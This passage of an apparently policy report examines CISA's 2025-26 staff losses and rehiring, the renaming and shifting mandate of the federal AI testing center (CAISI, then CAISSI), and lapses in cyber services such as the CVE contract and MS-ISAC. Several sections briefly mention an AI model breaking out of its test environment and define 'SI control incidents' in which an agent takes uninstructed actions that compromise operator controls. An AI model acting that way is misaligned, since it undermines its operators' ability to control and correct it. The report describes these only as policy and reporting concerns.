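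It would also have funded 476 more positions than CISA had people at the last reported count, so CISA could have made the "cut" without shrinking its workforce overall, and might have had room to hire. The transferred office, which had 286 funded positions in fiscal 2024, would take up some of that room. If all of those positions moved, about 190 would be left for other recruits.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that 301 of the positions the administration wanted to eliminate were vacant after layoffs and voluntary departures, and that CISA had judged none of them "mission-critical". Abolishing vacant positions saves money without dismissing anyone. But a manager can fill a vacancy as soon as a suitable candidate turns up, while an abolished job needs new funding first, so the request would have made part of the 2025 losses permanent.

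As of early December 2026, none of this had become law. The House subcommittee draft (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) dates from June 3, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its homeland security bill on November 12. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). CISA was running on the stopgap that expires on December 11. The White House budget office had sent Congress a list of exceptions for another stopgap lasting until March 31, as reported in Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). If Congress takes that route, Democrats, who won control of both chambers in November, will help decide CISA's budget halfway through the fiscal year it covers.

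### How people left

The first employees CISA lost in 2025 included probationary staff, who are new to their jobs and have weaker protection against dismissal. Bhakta (2026) reports in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that some of them worked on CISA's red teams. A red team attacks an organization's network, with its permission, to find weaknesses before a real intruder does. CISA also ended contracts for red-team work that year. Because contractors are not federal employees, losing them reduced what CISA could do without changing any number in the table.

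Many more employees left through buyouts. Under the government's deferred resignation program, employees who agreed to leave were paid until the end of the fiscal year. About 1,000 people had left by June 2025, and around 600 took a second offer from DHS, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, which relies on Axios's reporting at the time. According to an internal memo, virtually all of CISA's senior officials had left. Because pay continued after people agreed to leave, a payroll count from the summer of 2025 could include some who had already stopped working.

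DHS reportedly reassigned some of the remaining staff to immigration enforcement. A headcount may also miss this loss if the reassigned staff stay on CISA's books. Layoff notices followed in October 2025, during a lapse in appropriations. More people resigned during the 76-day DHS shutdown of early 2026.

MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees* attributes the loss of a third of the workforce to layoffs and to resignations during that shutdown. It leaves out the buyouts, and therefore most of what happened in the first half of 2025. The omission matters because a buyout lets employees decide who goes. Those with good prospects elsewhere have the most reason to accept, and the agency can't easily keep the ones it needs. A layoff at least lets managers choose which work to give up, although employment rules limit that choice.

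### Which divisions and regions would shrink most

The fiscal 2026 request shows where the administration wanted to cut, but it doesn't show where people left. Federal News Network took these figures from CISA's budget justification.

| Division | Positions before | Positions requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder engagement | 200 | 53 | −74% |
| Risk management operations | 179 | 58 | −68% |
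| Integrated operations | 827 | 500 | −40% |
| Mission support | 788 | 570 | −28% |
| Emergency communications | 104 | 80 | −23% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,267 | 1,063 | −16% |
| Infrastructure security | about 343 | 325 | −5% |

The cut to integrated operations was less severe than it looks because it included 224 positions in a chemical plant inspection program whose legal authority had expired in 2023. Excluding those positions, the division would have gone from 603 positions to 500, a reduction of 17 percent. In the cybersecurity division, most of the affected jobs were vacant or belonged to people who were already leaving.

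CISA's stakeholder engagement staff maintained its relations with companies, state governments and foreign partners. CISA needs those contacts to pass on its analysts' findings quickly. An administration that wants to protect technical work might still reasonably start its cuts with these staff, since they did not analyze malware.

Defense One reported that by mid-2025 at least half of CISA's regional offices and nearly all of its operational divisions had no permanent leader. The fiscal 2027 request would have cut another $42 million from regional operations and removed 71 of the field advisors who help local governments and utilities strengthen their defenses. It would have added 53 state coordinators, but 50 of them would be junior staff assisting the existing coordinators. In the earlier example, the water utility's manager calls a regional advisor before trying a national number. Under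 this plan, the manager would be more likely to find that the advisor had left, or to reach someone new to the job.

The same request would have cut the team that tests infrastructure operators' defenses by about 60 percent, which could mean 240 fewer tests. The part of CISA that handles threat hunting, vulnerability management and related work would have lost $15.2 million. CISA would therefore have kept more of its ability to analyze attacks than to help possible victims prepare for them.

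### Acting directors and nominees

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Bridget Bean and then Madhu Gottumukkala ran it as acting heads, and Andersen had taken over by the March 2026 hearing. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, was due to testify in the Senate in June 2025. He had withdrawn by spring 2026, and for a time CISA had no nominee. CISA's parent department also changed leaders when Markwayne Mullin replaced Kristi Noem as secretary of homeland security.

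The next nominee, Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, appeared before the Senate homeland security committee on November 19, 2026, 22 months into the vacancy. According to MeriTalk, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked him whether he would recommend a larger or smaller budget for CISA. He declined to choose, saying he would first study where the gaps were and return to the committee if CISA needed more money. He added that more money does not necessarily buy more security.

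That is a defensible answer from someone who has not yet seen the agency from the inside, but a company deciding whether to rely on CISA could learn little about the agency's future size from the person nominated to run it. LoSapio also would not commit to keeping a warning program that, according to Slotkin, CISA had used that July to brief Michigan and others about a threat to water systems.

The vacancy is shorter than the three to four years in Piper and Lewis's finding, so their result doesn't apply directly. Still, Andersen has led an ambitious hiring effort knowing that someone else might soon take over and set different priorities.

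### The administration's reasons

Administration officials have justified shrinking CISA mainly by saying that it strayed from its core mission of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, and that it helped suppress lawful speech.

The second complaint goes back to the 2020 election. Trump dismissed Chris Krebs, then CISA's director, after Krebs publicly vouched for the security of the vote. CISA had also worked with technology companies against false information online. In the fiscal 2027 budget, as quoted by AFCEA, the White House budget office said CISA's misinformation programs and outside engagement offices had served as a hub of the "censorship industrial complex". According to the security association ASIS International, CISA said under the Biden administration that it had never had censorship programs.

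That disputed history explains only a small part of the cuts. Noem linked the fiscal 2026 reductions to ending CISA's work on elections and misinformation. Federal News Network found that this work accounted for 14 positions and about $40 million, while the request would have cut 1,083 positions and nearly $500 million. The budget office later included the engagement offices in its accusation. Adding all 147 positions that the stakeholder engagement division would have lost brings the total to 161, or about 15 percent of the proposed position cuts.

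The core-mission argument is broader, and parts of the record support it. The fiscal 2027 request would have added $66 million to buy equipment and services for monitoring federal networks. It would also have moved bombing prevention and school safety to the states, which reflects an ordinary disagreement about what the federal government should do. The chemical inspectors no longer had a law to enforce, although CISA and some lawmakers had wanted Congress to renew it.

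But that core mission also includes protecting critical infrastructure, and the request would have cut that work heavily. Besides cutting field advisors and security tests, it would have removed three-quarters of the funding for CyberSentry, which runs sensors that detect intruders on infrastructure operators' networks. In the same budget, CISA called CyberSentry "a key capability" and said better technology would let it spend less. Better technology may lower the cost of the sensors, but it would not obviously replace 240 security tests. The request fits a narrower aim of defending the government's own networks and leaving more of the rest to the states and industry.

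Critics of the cuts came from both parties, though not with equal force. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, told Axios that depriving CISA of staff and leadership put national defense at risk. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, told Nextgov/FCW that Congress must make sure CISA has the resources it needs. Supporters justified the cuts on grounds of efficiency, Bhakta reports. Their argument gets some support from experts who doubted, even before 2025, how well CISA protected infrastructure. Those doubts are a reason to improve the agency, but they don't show that it would do better with fewer people.

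### From cutting to hiring

The reversal began while the administration was still asking Congress for fewer positions. In the spring of 2026, Andersen told employees that CISA planned to fill 329 "mission-critical" jobs. On June 9 he said that about 180 tentative offers would go out by the end of the month, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). Mullin then told a House subcommittee that he wanted to recruit about 600 people but not restore every lost job. He expected this to take at least 12 months after the Senate confirmed a director.

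Much of the urgency came from advances in AI. Officials feared that new models would let attackers find and exploit software flaws much faster, and Trump's June 2026 executive order gave CISA more work to do on this threat. Andersen said the order put "an awful lot of responsibility" on agencies like his.

New hires arrived slowly. Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* that in September about 250 recruits had passed screening and were waiting for security clearances. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that Andersen was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. On November 25 the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 mission-critical staff and expected more than 400 others in the coming months. It also said that the usual limits on CISA's hiring had been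 waived, MeriTalk reported.

Those two figures add up to Mullin's 600. The White House did not say how they would change CISA's total headcount, which also depends on how many people keep leaving. If CISA had about 2,300 employees in November, already including the 200, and nobody else left, another 400 would bring it to about 2,700. That is still 600 fewer than in January 2025, but more than the 2,528 full-time equivalents in the administration's request for fiscal 2027. Paying that many people for a full year would take more money than the president has asked for, or savings elsewhere.

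Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, warned that former CISA employees would be hard to win back after officials had publicly criticized the agency and pushed people out. CISA now wants to hire general infrastructure experts instead of advisors who specialize in one sector (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Andersen said he needs people who "can pivot from day to day".

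Relying on generalists makes sense for a short-staffed agency because they can handle whatever comes in. The drawback is that someone calling from a water plant may reach a person who has never been inside one.

CISA lost staff under Noem and began to rebuild under Mullin, with the same president in office throughout. A company that had planned for disruption only every four years would not have been prepared for either change.

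### What losing a third can do to one desk

A calculation shows how a cut of this size could affect the people who answer reports. The earlier estimate of slightly more than four people per round-the-clock seat left out vacation, illness and training. If these take up a fifth of a 40-hour week, each person has 32 hours left for the desk. Filling one seat for all 168 hours of the week then takes 168 / 32 = 5.25 people, and a desk with four seats takes 21.

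If that desk loses a third of its staff, the 14 people who remain can keep two seats filled day and night and a third for 16 hours a day. To fill all four seats, each person would have to spend 48 hours a week at the desk instead of 32, every week of the year. People can do that during an emergency, but many would not accept it for long, and each resignation would add to the hours of those who stayed.

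These numbers are illustrative because CISA's real duty roster is not public. Its managers may have protected the night shift by taking people from other work. Headcounts can't show whether they did, because a desk of 21 is less than 1 percent of 2,389 employees. CISA could lose a third of its workforce and keep the desk fully staffed, or close the desk with hardly any change in the total. Headcounts also don't show who has a clearance, who knows industrial control systems, or who is on the payroll but no longer at work.

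Rehiring can temporarily reduce the number of seats the desk can fill. Suppose the desk recruits seven people to get back to 21, none of them can yet work alone, and each takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The 14 veterans then have the working time of 12.6 people, so the desk can fill 2.4 seats instead of 2.7 until the recruits finish training.

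## Mandate documents: from AI Safety Institute to CAISI and CAISSI

CISA's legal tasks barely changed while its workforce shrank. The AI center's tasks rest only on a decision by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who rewrote them in June 2025. The task list stayed almost word for word the same when the center got its third name in autumn 2026, but the center's leadership, publications and role in the government's testing of AI models all changed that year.

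### The three task lists compared

The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists the institute's original tasks. Biden's officials wanted the institute to lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. The institute's May 2024 strategy set three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practices, and supporting institutions and coordination in the field.

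Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 3, 2025 statement announcing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lists six tasks. The center's page on the NIST website also listed six in late November 2026.

| Task | Institute, 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Security guidelines; help for industry with voluntary standards | Same |
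| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models | Lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks | Same |
| Risks covered | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Same |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | – | – |
| Test environments for outside researchers | Yes | – | – |
| Adversaries' AI systems | – | Assess capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
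| Work abroad | Align work with institutes in allied countries | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; seek US dominance of standards | Same |
| Receiving incident reports | – | – | – |

The 2025 rewrite kept most of the testing work. A developer that had been giving the institute early access to its models for cyber tests could continue to do so under the new list.

Lutnick dropped the test environments for outside researchers and the work on authenticating content, which would help people tell real photographs from synthetic ones. He also narrowed the risks to be studied. The earlier phrase, "known impacts", was broad enough to include fraud or discrimination. "Demonstrable" presumably excludes speculative dangers, but the three examples follow the words "such as", so other risks could qualify. Loss of human control is not among the examples, although a model that breaks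 out of its test environment poses a demonstrable risk in the ordinary sense. Officials could therefore use the wording to justify either studying such cases or leaving them out.

The word "safety" appears in none of the six tasks. Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This describes the institute oddly, because its standards and tests were voluntary. The binding reporting requirement in Biden's order was already no longer in effect.

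The biggest addition was the study of adversaries' systems, and the center's published work reflects it. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* mentions technical assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the center could test them without their developers' cooperation.

In 2023 the institute was supposed to coordinate with its counterparts in allied countries. Since June 2025 the center has had to both test American technology and argue against foreign regulation of it. This gives its staff a reason to avoid findings that a foreign regulator could cite. The concern is about incentives and does not depend on any known case of a distorted test.

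Cooperation with allies continued anyway. NIST's list of AI news includes a joint exercise by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute and a publication by an international network on AI measurement. Staff can evidently continue work that is no longer listed in the mandate, at least as long as their leaders don't object.

In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported a different planned name, citing two unnamed sources. One had seen an early draft of the announcement that gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. If that account is right, "safety" was dropped from the name in the last few weeks before the announcement, and the final wording may have been settled quickly.

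### The third name

In late September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order covers websites, public communications and other non-statutory documents, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. In July, reports still called the center CAISI. By October 12, CNA called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in a story from Reuters.

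The old name had to change under the order because it contained "AI". The order doesn't fully explain the new name, since simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The new name instead puts innovation before standards and keeps the abbreviation nearly intact.

The center's tasks did not change with its name. NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout the list. The only other difference is that the current page has "NIST staff" in the two places where Lutnick's statement named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the center's partner. That edit may predate the new name, and it does not change the center's work.

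The scope of the tasks is also unchanged for now, because the order defines "superintelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. AI researchers use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that officials had 60 days to develop a possible new federal definition, which would put the deadline in late November. If a new definition covered only the most capable systems, an incident involving an ordinary model could fall outside the center's tasks even if the list of tasks stayed the same.

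### How the office survived 2025

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describes Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

The Commerce Department announced the appointment of Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. She left in February 2025, and NIST dismissed some of its probationary employees soon afterward. The administration left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris that winter. According to Axios, the institute narrowly avoided major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team.

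The White House's AI Action Plan gave the center more work in July 2025. NIST counts seventeen assignments for the center in the plan, on subjects from security research to voluntary standards. In March 2026 the center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented its five focus areas (NIST, 2026). Three concern adoption and competition: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to use American AI, and tracking the contest with China. The other two are deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

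The center's funding did not grow with its workload. It gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, which matches the figure FedScoop gave for each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026. The Associated Press does not name the law or spending plan behind its number, so the figure still needs to be checked against the appropriations acts, even though the two reports agree. Congress usually funds NIST through a few large accounts and gives directions about small offices in an explanatory statement, which binds officials less strictly than the act itself. The figure could therefore be accurate even if the law does not reserve that amount for the center.

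A $10 million budget is small in any case. At the $160,000 per employee assumed earlier for CISA, it would pay for about 62 people and leave nothing for computing time.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the center's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within days of starting. The Associated Press reported that he was fired. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* instead cites the Washington Post's account that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, an AI developer then in a dispute with the administration.

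His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure, but NDTV noted that the administration did not give a reason. An unnamed department official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none sixteen weeks later.

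A vacancy of that length is ordinary in Washington, but Burns's removal may do more lasting harm. Most people who understand the most advanced models learned about them at a handful of companies. If having worked at the wrong one can end an appointment within a week, good candidates and staff who might want the job later have a reason to stay away.

### What happened to the agreements

The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in effect after the administration that made them left office. In spring 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine (2026). The new agreements provide for joint research and for testing models before and after release. If the 2024 agreements are still in force, five developers now have such agreements.

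But the center also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably including the two from 2024, to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. CDO Magazine does not specify which terms changed. Some changes may have suited the developers, but a company that had agreed in 2024 to let a safety institute examine its models was now renegotiating with an office whose tasks included promoting American AI abroad.

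A developer's lawyer, if cautious, would also want to know how widely test results are shared within the Commerce Department. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick promised that the center would regularly work with the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. In June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Lutnick then lifted the restrictions, saying that the company had addressed the government's concerns. NDTV does not connect the block to anything Anthropic had given the center, but the episode shows that the secretary who sets the center's tasks can also decide when a developer may put its models back on the market.

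### The halt in publication

According to the Associated Press, the center has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

The public record supports a narrower version of this claim. The center seems to have stopped publishing assessments of particular models, but it still publishes guidance. In late November the newest item on its page was its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on June 16. That assessment was already public when Fall resigned in July, so a halt in model assessments since midsummer is plausible. But the page is incomplete. It doesn't list the guidance on AI incidents that the center published with two other agencies in October, which appears in NIST's wider list of AI news.

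A developer might not mind if the center withholds test results, since this protects the developer's secrets and spares it embarrassment. But other companies no longer learn what the center has found, and outsiders have a harder time judging whether its tests are any good.

### Testing shifts toward the security agencies and the White House

The best-documented shift is in the June 2, 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

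The order does not mention the center and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST's director. This does not formally contradict the center's mandate, which covers unclassified evaluations. But Lutnick had made the center the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, and a year later the president set up another route for the most sensitive cyber tests. The center was also missing from Gold Eagle, a July 2026 White House program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department took part.

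The order calls for suitable confidentiality and nondisclosure rules when developers share models. Like most executive orders, it includes a clause barring anyone from enforcing it in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law or its own contract.

Accounts of a move toward the White House rest on unnamed officials. On October 12, The Information cited a White House official in reporting a plan to transfer three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left. The White House official blamed the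 move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department.

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is consistent with The Information's account but doesn't fully confirm it, because informal reporting is a smaller change than a transfer and the former officials may not have known the final arrangement.

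Trump publicly created a Super Intelligence Force in October, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its subjects include how AI companies report breaches and hacks, and it has 120 days, until early 2027, to make recommendations. The center's role in reporting could therefore change again within months.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that such appointments show that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Both could be true, and more money would help such a small office a lot.

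### An address for incident reports

Neither CAISI nor CAISSI has had incident reports on its task list, but other documents have given the center a role in them. The AI Action Plan has a section on federal capacity for AI incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan as directing NIST, including the center, to work with industry so that standards and response frameworks cover AI.

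On October 16, 2026, the center, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers, also listed under that date in NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*. The agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident it would be the target. The agencies do not count an attack in which an outsider tricks the agent as the primary cause of a control incident, because they treat the resulting actions as instructed.

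Developers should first meet their legal duties, including any duty to report to CISA. The agencies then ask them to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with the center and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices are intended mainly for organizations that train and test highly capable agents before release.

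This partly fills the gap described at the start, because a developer whose model undermines human oversight during a test now has somewhere to report it.

But the center's role rests on a voluntary guide, and NIST had not added that role to the task list by late November. The ten practices don't commit the center to answering at night or sending help. According to National Law Review, they also don't address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. National Law Review advises having lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, which could slow down a report.

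MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to update its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunctions, and to study how organizations should share information. More than 400 people took part in the workshop behind these plans. The plans amount to a serious program of guidance, but writing guidance takes a different kind of staff from responding to incident reports.

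### Continuity, or a mandate that follows whoever holds office

One reading of this history is that the technical work continued under new names. The center has stayed at NIST, it still tests models for cyber and biological dangers, and its agreements with developers survived a change of president. It even kept working with the UK institute after Lutnick dropped allied cooperation from the list. On this view, a developer can expect much the same treatment from the center in 2029 as in 2024, and should share test results freely, learn whom to call, and ignore the name changes.

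The other reading is that the mandate changes with whoever holds office. Lutnick removed tasks that the previous administration valued and added ones that fit his own administration's priorities. The center reopened its agreements to match, and the president later gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. A developer that accepts this reading will consider its standing with the administration before it shares anything. It might readily report that a foreign company had copied its model, since the center now has a related task. It would be slower to describe how its own model escaped control, especially during a dispute with the White House.

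The first reading better explains the testing, while the second better explains who directs the center and what happens to its results. This holds even without the claims from unnamed officials. Lutnick's rewrite, the renegotiated agreements, Fall's departure and the June 2026 order are all on the public record, and they show that officials can redirect the center quickly. They don't show that anyone has misused a developer's information, and neither the Associated Press nor NDTV describes such a case.

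The changes of 2026 may also have had reasons other than politics. AI models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws that year, so any president might have brought in the NSA and wanted the testers close by. The motive makes little practical difference to a developer if the people who receive its information change either way. As at CISA, these changes all came under one president, and here also under one secretary.

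The earlier model of a reporter's choice shows why one developer might reasonably act on both readings at once. If the yearly risk is again 0.15 over four years, the chance of continuity is 0.52. If the benefit of sharing is 3 in every case, the expected benefit is about 1.57. All these numbers are assumptions.

| What the developer could share | Cost of disclosure | Extra loss if promises fail | Total expected cost | Share? |
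|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cyber test results | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Full account of a control incident | 1 | 4 | 2.91 | No |
| The same account, with strong legal protection | 1 | 1 | 1.48 | Yes, narrowly |

The developer keeps sending test results but withholds its account of the incident. Officials who counted only agreements and completed tests would think the relationship was healthy, and would have no way of knowing how many incident reports had been withheld.

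## Interruptions of service: lapsed contracts, ended councils and shutdowns

Interruptions come closer than headcounts and task lists to showing whether people who needed CISA got worse service, because each has a date after which users lacked something they had before. New political leaders ended some services on purpose, Congress cut off others by failing to pass a budget, and one nearly stopped because nobody had yet extended a contract.

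| Interruption | Began | What followed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon | January 20, 2025 | Inquiry left unfinished | New leaders |
| Partnership council for infrastructure | March 2025 | Successor still taking shape in September 2026 | New leaders |
| CVE catalogue of software flaws | Due April 16, 2025 | CISA extended the contract the night before | Late contract renewal |
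| Information center for emergency services | June 1, 2025 | Officials pointed users to other sources | Budget cut |
| Free membership of MS-ISAC | October 1, 2025 | Paid membership | New leaders, at the end of an agreement |
| Government-wide lapse in appropriations | October 1, 2025 | Funding back after 43 days | Deadlock in Congress |
| Short DHS lapse | January 31, 2026 | Funding back after 3 days | Deadlock in Congress |
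| Long DHS lapse | February 14, 2026 | Funding back after 76 days | Deadlock in Congress |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Rule due October 2025 | Under White House review since October 1, 2026 | Industry objections, then deadlock |

### A contract extended on its last night

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each software flaw its own number, so a vendor's patch, a CISA warning and a company's scanning tool can all refer to the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, maintains the catalogue, and DHS has traditionally paid for it each year, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

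On April 15, 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum wrote to the CVE Program's board that the "contracting pathway" for MITRE's work on the program would expire the next day. In the letter, which the security company ThreatDown (2025) reproduced, he predicted that national vulnerability databases and advisories would deteriorate if the service were interrupted. The $57.8 million contract included an option to extend it to March 16, 2026, according to federal contract documents cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025). CISA used that option on the night of April 15. Its spokesperson confirmed the extension the next morning and called the program an agency priority, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

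The catalogue therefore kept running, and nobody had to take it over. Users had about a day's warning that a service they had relied on for 25 years might be interrupted, which was too little time to arrange a replacement.

An option is an extension whose terms both sides have already agreed on, so a disagreement with MITRE probably didn't cause the delay. Computer Weekly (2025) reported that Barsoum later said CISA had identified "incremental funding", which points to a problem with money or internal approval. TechTarget's *News brief* describes CISA as reversing course after appearing ready to let the contract expire. Barsoum's letter gives some support to the funding or approval explanation. Before the public protest that might have changed officials' minds, he wrote that the government was making "considerable efforts" to keep MITRE in its role.

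CVE came close to failing only one of the four tests, reachability. MITRE's staff and skills were unaffected, the catalogue still covered the same flaws, and confidentiality matters little for public entries.

The extension also moved the next deadline to March 16, 2026, which fell 30 days into the long DHS funding lapse. *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps* (2026), the written testimony for a House hearing nine days later, includes acting director Nick Andersen's account of what the shutdown had disrupted at CISA. He mentions no break in CVE.

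### An inquiry without investigators

The Cyber Safety Review Board studied major cyber incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board studies plane crashes. DHS set it up under a 2021 executive order by President Biden. Its members were federal officials and private experts. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

On January 20, 2025, DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US telecommunications networks that Forno described as still going on that October. DHS said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources and put national security first. The new leaders plainly chose to end the memberships, since this happened on inauguration day and no contract or budget had run out.

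Ending the Cyber Safety Review Board had no immediate effect on companies in the middle of a break-in, because the board did not answer calls or send teams. CISA and the FBI could still track the intruders. The loss was slower, because the board's job had been to publish an account of what went wrong, including mistakes by companies and the government. Its 2024 report on an intrusion at Microsoft criticized the company's security culture. An agency that depends on Microsoft's daily cooperation might hesitate to make that criticism.

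Without members, the board couldn't investigate anything, so it failed the test of being able to act. Applying the mandate test would not have revealed this problem, because DHS could remove all the board's members without abolishing it. Any company that had voluntarily answered the board's questions had already taken on the burden of disclosure described in the earlier model, but did not get the report that was supposed to justify it.

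### Private meetings with government

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council gave companies a legal way to talk to officials in private. Federal law generally requires groups that give the government collective advice to announce their meetings and open them to the public. DHS exempted the council from those rules in 2006 so that, for example, water companies could jointly describe a weakness in their equipment without revealing it to attackers.

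Secretary Noem ended the council in March 2025. She could do so without asking Congress because a secretary had created it. In July, Axios' *Top U.S. cyber agency keeps shrinking under Trump 2.0* reported that a major information-sharing council, presumably this one, had shut down. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group for sharing threat information, told Axios that companies were still waiting to see what would change.

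By summer 2026, CISA had established the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience-Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) to expand information sharing with industry, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026). But Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026) reported that CISA was still setting up a new industry coordination structure on September 10. By then, the gap in industry coordination had lasted about 18 months.

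Individual companies could still phone CISA about an incident throughout that time, but they had lost a protected place to compare notes as a group. An analyst who hears from six utilities in one meeting may notice that they all bought the same faulty controller, whereas six separate reports might take weeks to arrive, if all six companies report at all. The closure therefore directly hurt confidentiality and indirectly weakened CISA's ability to act.

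The amount of information companies withheld as a result is harder to estimate. Some had other channels, such as private information-sharing groups or officials they already knew. A new structure could also be better than the old one.

### From free membership to a fee

The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments, many of them too small to employ a security specialist. For years, MS-ISAC had used federal money to offer its members threat alerts, a round-the-clock operations center and help with incidents at no charge.

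CISA withdrew part of the funding in March 2025 and let the remaining agreement end on September 30. The nonprofit began charging for membership the next day. CISA said the agreement had reached its planned end and that it would support local governments directly through grants and free services.

The official explanation is accurate but incomplete. CVE's contract also had an end date, and CISA extended it. When an agreement expires, leaders can let a service end without announcing its closure. The March cut, made six months before the agreement ended, also suggests that they chose to let this service end.

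The center still helps towns that pay its fee, while others can turn to CISA, their state government or a private firm. *Oversight Hearing*, then acting director Gottumukkala's (2026) written testimony to House appropriators, reports that DHS offered $91.7 million in cybersecurity grants to states and territories and $12.1 million to tribal governments in 2025. Grants can pay for better defenses, but they are of little use to a town official who needs someone to call in the middle of the night.

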